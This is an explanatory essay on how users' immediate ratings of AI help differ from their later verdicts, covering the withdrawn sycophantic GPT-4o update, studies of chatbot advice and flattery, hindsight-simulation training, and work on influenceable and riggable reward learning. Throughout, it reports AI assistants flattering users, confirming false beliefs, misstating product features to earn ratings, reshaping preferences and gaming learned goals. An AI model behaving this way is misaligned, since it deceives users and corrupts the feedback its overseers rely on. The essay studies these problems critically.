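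Adding a past self could change this. When the term began in September, the student wanted to understand statistics, so suppose she would have scored written answers 2 and coaching 9. The later scores still cancel out, but coaching now has the higher weighted total if her September self gets more than 5/7 of the weight given to her self on the night of the assignment. Whether it should get that much depends on how much an aim matters once she has given it up, which the calculation can't determine.

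## How AI users rate help at the time and how they fare later

Users of AI assistants can rate an answer right away by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under it. Finding out how they fare later is harder. Researchers have asked users how they feel some weeks afterwards, looked at what they went on to do, and given them tests to take without AI.

A bad later outcome doesn't show that users have changed their verdict on the help they received. A student who fails an exam after relying on a chatbot hasn't benefited, but she might still endorse the way it helped her, perhaps because she thinks an assistant should do what adults ask of it. Researchers have seldom asked users whether they still endorse the help. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the gap between approval and benefit, and much less of it concerns whether users who approve of help at the time endorse it later.

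### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional reward signal in training, and had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting excessive agreement and flattery. The clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

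The new version complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went with the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

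In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account mentions asking the users who liked the update in the trial what they thought of it afterwards, so it is unclear whether they enjoyed the flattery and then regretted it, as OpenAI's wording suggests. Those who complained after the release may have been different people, and few users can have had the new version long enough to see how its advice turned out.

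OpenAI judged the model partly by its own written standards, which discourage sycophancy. The episode therefore shows that users' approval can conflict with a developer's view of what is good for them, which is different from conflicting with their own later judgment. Long-term satisfaction wouldn't measure endorsement either, because the student who is content after a term of having answers written for them would score well on it.

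### What users report weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

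Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the people who had chatted about hobbies, since the chatbot made suggestions to them too. When asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, the personal-problem group answered no more favorably than the hobby group. On a combined score from questionnaires about mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being, the personal-problem group did slightly worse than the hobby group just after the conversation and about the same at the follow-up.

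People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. But this difference was just as large in the hobby group. Following almost any advice may make people feel a little better. They may also credit advice because they chose to follow it, much as people remember the merits of an option they picked. Luettgau and colleagues didn't control who followed the advice, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

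The trial's question comes closer to a later verdict than a mood questionnaire does, because it is about the advice, but it covers only whether the advice made people feel better. A man whom the chatbot told to have a lump examined might feel much worse three weeks later and still be certain that the advice was right. Someone else might feel better for having avoided a difficult conversation with her sister, yet already suspect that the advice was bad. Nobody asked the participants whether they endorsed the advice, so the trial shows a gap between people's readiness to act on AI advice and its benefit to them, but not whether they later endorsed it. The trial also used another conversation as its comparison, rather than no conversation.

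Immediate ratings sometimes agree with what people report later. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that tries to change how people think about a breakup. Right after a single session, users rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.92 out of 10 on average. A control group that only answered survey questions in an app rated the app 5.80. In the chatbot group, 61.7% reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19.3% of the control group. A week later the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%, and the researchers report that the chatbot also reduced distress in a sustained way.

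This is a good reason not to assume that people who enjoy a conversation with a chatbot are being misled. But a week is short, and the later figures include only people who answered the second survey, which disappointed users may have been less likely to do. The follow-up measured insight and distress, so it shows that approval and benefit went together, but not that users would endorse the chatbot's approach to their breakup.

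*Tailored to you* (2026) measured regret among people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions. For some of them, the chatbot personalized its answers using either a survey they had filled in or its memory of earlier conversations. Neither of these groups reported significantly more regret than a control group about the information they had shared or the decisions they had made during the study. In all the groups, participants rated the chatbot as more competent as the sessions went on, while their ratings of the appropriateness of its answers stayed about the same.

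So personalization seems to have won people's approval without causing later regret, at least during the study. But the question was about the participants' own choices. If someone told a chatbot about her marriage, whether or not she regrets it doesn't show whether she thinks the chatbot did anything wrong or gave poor advice.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

Sometimes users regret what an assistant helped them do and tell it so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such remarks in conversations with Claude. They used a language model to classify conversations by what they call disempowerment potential, which is the potential to lead a user to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that aren't really hers, or act against her own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to text a romantic partner, apparently sent its answer word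 for word, and came back for the next message.

The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe problems were rare. The most common was a potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

Users had rated a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. The ratings were much lower than average when the transcript suggested that a user had actually acted against her values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

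In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users perceive these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That may be right, but the ratings are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The researchers compared different conversations and didn't track how the same users' ratings changed over time. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret. A user who sent a message Claude wrote and was delighted with the reply would probably not have counted as a case of harm, so low ratings among the counted cases are unsurprising. Sharma and colleagues also attribute the low ratings to the signs of regret.

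The users' own words are more informative than the ratings. "You made me do stupid things" blames the assistant and comes close to saying that it was wrong to help in this way. "I should have listened to my own intuition" mostly blames the user. Both remarks were spontaneous, so they avoid the problem of patients telling their doctors what the doctors want to hear. But they come from only about 50 conversations, which leave out users who regretted a message without telling Claude and users who were glad they had sent one but saw no reason to mention it.

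Users who had come to believe something false reacted differently. Some adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and appear to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and conversations of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Most of these users showed no regret and, like Harman's explorer, were glad because of misleading evidence. A developer who asked them again later might well get the same verdict, based on the same false belief.

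Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to reward an assistant. They took 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from an assistant, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as Claude's answers overall. Anthropic had trained this particular model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It neither strongly rewarded disempowerment, as the raw clicks might have suggested it would, nor did much to discourage it.

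Nobody asked any of these users later whether they endorsed Claude's help. Anthropic suggests future research using interviews with users, analysis of several conversations with the same person, and randomized trials. An interviewer could ask a user whether Claude should have drafted the message to her ex-husband, regardless of how he replied. In the RLHS study, people rated an assistant's help again with hindsight, but the study didn't collect their judgments about whether the assistant had decided well.

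### What users go on to do

Users can also express a judgment by following advice or by coming back for more. People usually follow advice before they know its consequences, so the high rate in the UK trial is better evidence of their judgment at the time than of their later one. Participants who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so. Their ratings of how valuable, concrete or safe the advice was did not improve the prediction of whether they would follow it. They were also no less likely to follow high-stakes advice than low-stakes advice.

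Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what flattery does to people who ask for advice about a conflict. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

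In the first of two experiments on people, 804 participants imagined being in such a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. Participants then rated the chatbot and said how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

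| Effect of flattery on average ratings | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would therefore reward answers that made them less inclined to apologize.

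Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do just after reading or talking, not what they did later. Someone who felt vindicated at first might still have contacted the other person a few days later. The effects were also smaller for people's own disputes than for imagined ones, which suggests some caution about how much would remain after a month. Being less willing to apologize isn't always bad for the user. The forum's vote gives some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes, but the researchers heard only one side of the real ones, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. Nobody went back to ask participants whether they endorsed the chatbot's support. The experiments show that people can approve of an answer that probably serves them, and certainly serves the other person, less well.

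A later, longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers found that flattery made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

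If this is right, a user's growing preference for the chatbot is poor evidence that it is good for her, because she may prefer it partly because she enjoys other people less. The effect also resembles the fable of the fox who decides he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach, though the user can still reach other people. The researchers asked participants how helpful the conversations were, how satisfied they were with their social lives and what they had done on the chatbot's advice. Those answers bear on approval and benefit, but not on whether a participant who learned of the effect would still endorse having had a flattering chatbot.

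People who keep using chatbots for company may also fare worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots as companions predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But users chose whether to continue, and someone who is getting lonelier for other reasons has more reason to. The researchers also lost touch with almost two-thirds of the original group. They adjusted their statistics for this, but they can't know how the missing users would have answered.

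A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues varied the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation people had with it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the trial's updated report found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. The trial can't show which, because the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot.

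Both studies measured how people were doing, not what they thought of the chatbot's help. At the second survey of Character.AI users, 108 people had stopped using chatbots altogether. Some may have concluded that the companionship was bad for them. Others may have met someone, got bored or disliked a change to the service, and quitting alone doesn't show which reason applied.

### What tests show

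An independent test can reveal an effect that users haven't noticed. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a choice close to that between writing the student's assignment and coaching her. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. While practicing math problems, one group could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give them answers. A second group used a version that teachers helped design, which gave hints instead. A third group had only its usual materials. All the students then took an exam without help.

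Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and students with the tutoring version did 127% better. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those without AI (for example, about 50 instead of 60). Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without AI.

Bastani and colleagues also surveyed the students about their own learning. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot had learned less but didn't think so. Those who had used the tutoring version mistakenly thought it had helped them do better on the exam. Like the developers in METR's first trial, who believed that AI had sped them up, the students seem to have noticed how smoothly the work went but not what effect the AI had.

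These results partly support the story of the statistics student. Giving students answers left them less prepared, and giving them hints avoided this, but hints didn't prepare them any better than ordinary practice. A coached student who thanks the assistant for her pass is right if it would otherwise have written the answer for her, but she might have done just as well without it if she would otherwise have done the assignment by herself.

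The exam also came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show what students remembered at the end of the year. In the survey, students reported what they thought they had learned, not whether they endorsed receiving a chatbot that gives answers. Students who saw their results might have wished for the tutoring version, or might have said they were free to ignore the answers and should have been more careful. The experiment establishes a gap between how much students thought they had learned and how much they had, but not between approval and endorsement.

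Some other research on schoolwork has found similar results, but not all of it has. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, as part of growing evidence that AI leads students to skip the mental work that learning requires. In a separate experiment, however, undergraduates who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic did better than those who could not on tests taken without it, both immediately and a week later. Many of them had used it to explain difficult ideas rather than to write for them. An assistant that a student likes can therefore also teach her something, depending partly on what she asks it to do.

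Exams are useful here because students, teachers and researchers roughly agree on what math practice is for. But most of the conversations with Claude that users regretted were about partners and relatives, where there is no comparable test. If a woman and her friends disagree a year later about whether she should have sent a message to her brother, a researcher has no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

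## Training AI systems on the later verdict

If users' ratings miss what happens to them afterwards, a developer can try collecting the ratings later. Ratings have a large influence on an assistant because of how RLHF works. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to thousands of these choices. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers the first is

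1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves.

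Raters usually compare answers right after reading them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this works well when people can judge success at once, for example by checking whether a program runs. It works less well when the value of an answer depends on what the user does next.

### Rating a forecast

A shopper who rates a sales chatbot before her television arrives has to guess how well the television will suit her, largely from what the chatbot told her. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating by helping her choose a better television or by making her expect more from a bad one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF rewards the chatbot for both.

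They describe the problem with two quantities. Let *U* be the user's utility, which adds up how well things go for her after the conversation, judged by her own preferences and counting later moments somewhat less. Then:

- *Foresight value* is the average *U* she expects, given what she believes after talking to the assistant.
- *Hindsight value* is the average *U* that a world model predicts, where a world model is a system that forecasts the consequences of people's actions.

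Her choices after the conversation affect both quantities, as they should, since a shopper who believes a false claim will buy the wrong television. The two differ in that the conversation also changes the beliefs she uses to calculate foresight value, whereas the developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

Suppose a television has a 30% chance of meeting a shopper's needs. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it assures her that the television is ideal, she becomes 95% confident and buys it. The foresight value, based on her confidence, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value, based on the true odds, is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The false assurance therefore scores higher than the truth when ratings are based on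 foresight and lower when they are based on hindsight.

Liang and colleagues point out that the world model needn't be perfect, because nothing the chatbot says can make the model's errors worse. But the chatbot can still benefit from existing errors. If the world model wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of suiting her, the false assurance would have a hindsight value of 0.20, which is higher than the value of telling the truth.

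They also prove that longer hindsight makes comparisons between assistants more accurate. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which each step counts less than the one before, and let *R* be the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step. After *N* steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the user's preferences do not change.

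### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing raters to bad ones may be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In their shopping version, training goes as follows:

1. A language model plays a customer with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It talks to the chatbots of two stores.
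2. The simulated customer buys one of three options or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The simulated customer picks the store whose service was better.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both customer and world model. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). The chatbot could see a table of prices and features that the customer had to ask about.

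The researchers checked whether the help was good by calculating a score they call true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer pays $500 for another suitable one, the score is 400/500 = 0.8.

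In one test conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A, at $1,860, and option C, at $1,438, both had it. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C, which resulted in a utility of 1.

The averages for Llama-2-7B show the same pattern:

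| Training signal | Simulated satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with the larger model predicting outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model predicting outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings left its simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied, although they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings helped even when the model predicting outcomes was as small as the chatbot.

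Training with hindsight on shopping alone also seems to have made the chatbots more truthful on other tasks. On a benchmark of several tasks that test for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked a chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

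| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People gave the two chatbots similar immediate ratings. After they learned what they had bought, their rating of the RLHF chatbot fell by more than a point, while their rating of the RLHS chatbot barely changed. Immediate ratings also correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the RLHF chatbot. So an immediate rating can be good evidence of benefit if the assistant hasn't learned to inflate it.

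The result is less general than a reader might expect from a study with 200 participants. They saw only ten shopping scenarios in total, and the chatbots' answers came from a prepared set, so an unusually misleading answer in one scenario would have affected everyone who saw it.

The study also follows the later verdict for only a short time. Participants typically finished in five minutes, and in that same session they learned only whether the item met a requirement the researchers had given them. That is enough to correct a false belief about a television, but the study can't show what people would think after living with advice about a career or a marriage, when they might no longer want what they wanted at first.

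Even in hindsight, a customer can lack information that would change her verdict. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. A customer who learns only that her dishwasher has adjustable racks will be satisfied and won't know that she overpaid. The researchers also tried a version of training that revealed everything about all the options, but real customers rarely see all that information.

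Simulation has an advantage over a single person's later verdict because it can average out luck. A customer may blame a chatbot for recommending a sensible purchase that happens to break. But over thousands of simulated purchases, honest recommendations that work out nine times in ten will earn better ratings than exaggerations that usually disappoint.

This depends on the world model getting the frequencies of outcomes about right, and a developer could distort them while trying to make the simulation more realistic. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that training an accurate model on judgments of which of two outcomes is, for instance, more realistic moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes outside the reference set. Training on outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. Judging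 one outcome more realistic than another doesn't necessarily indicate how much more common it is, which a forecast needs to get right.

The simulated raters also have to resemble real ones. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten shopping scenarios, and their model always preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people. But shopping for a television with a stated requirement is an easy case. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of personalized research reports real users would like. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training on simulated conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulated users were sufficiently human-like.

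### Waiting for real consequences

Researchers have also begun to collect later verdicts from people using assistants in everyday life. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts users to rate a conversation about a subject such as travel, shopping or job applications, then looks for a related event. If someone asks a chatbot about holiday destinations and later receives a booking confirmation, BITE prompts them to say whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

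Over two weeks, eight people rated 182 conversations and rated 71 of them again. Their trust ratings changed more than chance would easily explain, and most changes were downward. Participants said they changed their minds after checking other sources or revisiting their options, not merely because time had passed.

The study had eight participants, so it tests the method more than the assistants. It also missed help that led to no detectable event, such as good advice not to book a trip. But it collects a person's own verdict after real consequences, which RLHS does not. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't use the ratings to train a model, and they don't claim that the later rating is the correct one.

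Training on such ratings would be hard when the consequences take months to appear. By December, the statistics student might have had two hundred conversations with her assistant, attended lectures and borrowed a friend's notes. Her rating at the end of term doesn't show which conversations helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, even if it measures the wrong thing. They still want developers to measure regret and progress toward goals, and to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being.

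Some later signals are plentiful but aren't verdicts. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender system whose ideal reward is 1 if a user returns within a set period and 0 otherwise. A user may return because the recommendations were useful or because she can't stop. An assistant that met her needs in one evening might score poorly on this measure.

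A longer wait before the verdict also gives the assistant more time to change the person who will judge it. Judging the help in hindsight removes the assistant's incentive to mislead her about what will happen, but leaves its incentive to change what she wants.

### When the help changes the rater

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed. In an ordinary model of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world and a single reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, an action can also change the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The same action can be good by one function and bad by another, so someone has to decide which function to judge it by.

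In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits, because that satisfies her more. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a way of eating that she had asked the assistant to prevent.

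Carroll and colleagues also show why it doesn't help to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it changes what he wants, and he scores each further one at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will show him the first one.

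Scoring everything by the person's final values is even more permissive, because her original objection doesn't count at all. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this method, since raters judge a conversation after it has affected them. Liang and colleagues treat the same rating as a forecast of how things will turn out. Both descriptions are right, because the rating comes after the conversation but before its consequences. A rater may have been misled about the outcome, persuaded to want something else, or both.

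An invented case shows the difficulty with choosing either end. Ruth likes thrillers and asks an assistant what to read. It could help her in three ways:

- *Inform her.* It tells her which new thrillers suit her taste, and her taste stays the same.
- *Reshape her.* It flatters her and supplies endless serials of its own until she wants little else.
- *Teach her.* It introduces her to harder novels and explains what people see in them, and she comes to prefer them.

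The table scores each kind of help out of 10, first by Ruth's current values and then by the values the help would leave her with.

| Help | Score by her old values | Score by her new values |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | 6 | 6 |
| Reshaping | 2 | 9 |
| Teaching | 4 | 8 |

If the assistant is judged by Ruth's final values, it should reshape her, but if it is judged by her initial values, it should inform her rather than teach her, because she now finds difficult novels a chore. Teaching is not the best choice under either rule, even if Ruth would be grateful for it and could explain why.

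Pettigrew's proposal for changing selves suggests averaging the two scores, which selects teaching only within a narrow range of weights. If Ruth's old values get weight *w* and her new ones 1 − *w*, teaching scores 8 − 4*w*, reshaping 9 − 7*w*, and informing 6, so teaching wins when *w* is between 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose a more skillful assistant reshapes her so thoroughly that she scores the result 10. Reshaping then scores 10 − 8*w*, and teaching never wins outright. All three options tie at 6 when *w* is 1/2, reshaping wins when *w* is lower, and informing wins when it is higher. Any fixed weighting therefore protects Ruth less as the assistant gets better at producing satisfied people.

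Relying on a person's initial values has worse results when those values are bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he first uses a therapy chatbot. If the developer trains the chatbot on the values he holds then, it may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them.

A system that ignores a person's later values can still change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial values will push him into that life and keep him there.

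### What the remedies give up

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three already described, which score by the person's values at each moment, at the end or at the start. They find that each either permits influence the person may not want or forbids too much. The table shows how the other five apply to Ruth, assuming that she would have kept her taste for thrillers if nobody had intervened.

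| Remedy | Likely result for Ruth | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the values she would have had without the assistant | Informing | Any improvement in her values that depends on the assistant |
| Forbid any change to how her values would otherwise develop | Informing | Teaching, and perhaps most useful help |
| Train the assistant to consider only the next step | Whatever pleases her tonight, including flattery | Planning, without removing the incentive to flatter |
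| Choose one set of values as the right one | Teaching, if those values favor difficult novels | Neutrality, since someone has to choose |
| Allow only help that no attainable set of values rates below doing nothing | Possibly no help | Any help that some version of her would reject |

Neither a short nor a long planning horizon is always safer, so having a system consider only the next step is an imperfect remedy. A system that plans further ahead has more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from having done so, which is why converting Bob is worthwhile over three steps but not over one. But a system that plans only one step ahead can't take slow damage into account. For example, misleading headlines attract clicks immediately but gradually erode readers' trust in a website. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem. Giving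 more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, could therefore reduce one kind of harmful influence while strengthening the incentive for another.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last remedy in the table. They call help "unambiguously desirable" if every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction. Suppose that, by Ruth's present values, leaving her alone scores 3, reshaping her values scores 2, and teaching her scores 4. Reshaping fails the test, and teaching passes so far. But the test also includes the values Ruth would have if an assistant had reshaped her. If, with those values, she would prefer no help to difficult novels, teaching fails too. Values she would acquire only through manipulation can therefore rule out teaching. Excluding those values requires a judgment about which changes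 are legitimate, and the rule was meant to avoid that judgment.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that developers have to make this judgment. They propose regulating how an assistant influences people's preferences over time, so that changes remain coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This would allow an assistant to teach Ruth. But developers would have to measure each of these conditions, and for manipulation and reflection they would face the same disputes as philosophers who try to distinguish education from brainwashing.

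Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. Answers vary with the wording and with whether people choose, rate or price the options. A developer who asks Ruth each month whether she is glad of her new reading habits may influence her verdict as well as record it. Personalization doesn't avoid these problems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalization targets the preferences a system currently infers, and so doesn't account for how the user may change.

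### A goal the system can influence

A related problem arises when a system learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 if medicine is the goal. A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother, which means the child is choosing the goal while appearing to learn it.

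Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, there is some relabeling of its possible goals under which the system will choose a course that is certain to be worse by *every* goal it might learn.

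A riggable system may also avoid asking questions whose answers would lower its reward. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor", which is the less rewarding answer. As long as the agent asked neither parent, its goal remained an even mixture of banker and doctor. It went straight for the banker's money without asking, which scored 4.9 points by the mixed goal but −0.1 by the correct one. An assistant trained on later verdicts could have a similar incentive if it can affect which users give them, for instance by discouraging dissatisfied users from answering a follow-up survey.

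A system can still gain by changing its goal even if it can't make one goal more likely than another. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change the goal to having its opponent win. Either way, the chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the goal. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger condition, under which the goal depends only on facts that the system can't affect.

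They illustrate this with three instructions about an envelope:

- *Maximize the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.* The system can't change what the envelope contains.
- *Maximize the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.* The system can write its own.
- *Maximize the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if nobody had turned you on.* The system can still write a note, but the note no longer affects its goal.

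Training on Ruth's original request resembles the first instruction, and training on her later verdict resembles the second. Training that resembles the third would use the values she would have had if the assistant had never helped her. Armstrong and colleagues show that this method can make any learning process safe from the system's influence. In the simulation where the riggable agent avoided its parents, the agent using this method correctly went for the doctor's stethoscope.

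For Ruth, however, the third instruction has the same drawback as scoring by the values she would have had without the assistant. If she would have gone on reading only thrillers, nothing she learns from the harder novels can count in their favor. Someone also has to estimate what she would have wanted, which neither Ruth nor the developer can observe.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. To avoid this, developers would have to settle a great deal in advance. But users often discover what they want from an assistant by using it, and a developer who lets Ruth correct the assistant's goal next month has to accept that the assistant may have influenced her correction.

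## What an assistant may do when it expects the verdicts to differ

No matter how a developer trains an assistant, it can only forecast the student's later verdict, because she asks for help months before her exam. Suppose it thinks she will probably be delighted with a written answer tonight and regret it in December. It could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the student gets | Whose judgment decides |
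|---|---|---|
| Do as asked | The finished assignment | Hers, tonight |
| Do as asked, with a warning | The assignment and a sentence about the exam | Hers, tonight, with a fact she may have overlooked |
| Ask about her aims | A question, then whichever help suits her answer | Hers about the goal, the assistant's about the means |
| Offer both kinds of help | A choice between the assignment and coaching | Hers, though the assistant words the choice |
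| Coach against her request | Three hours of coaching | The assistant's, based on its forecast of hers |

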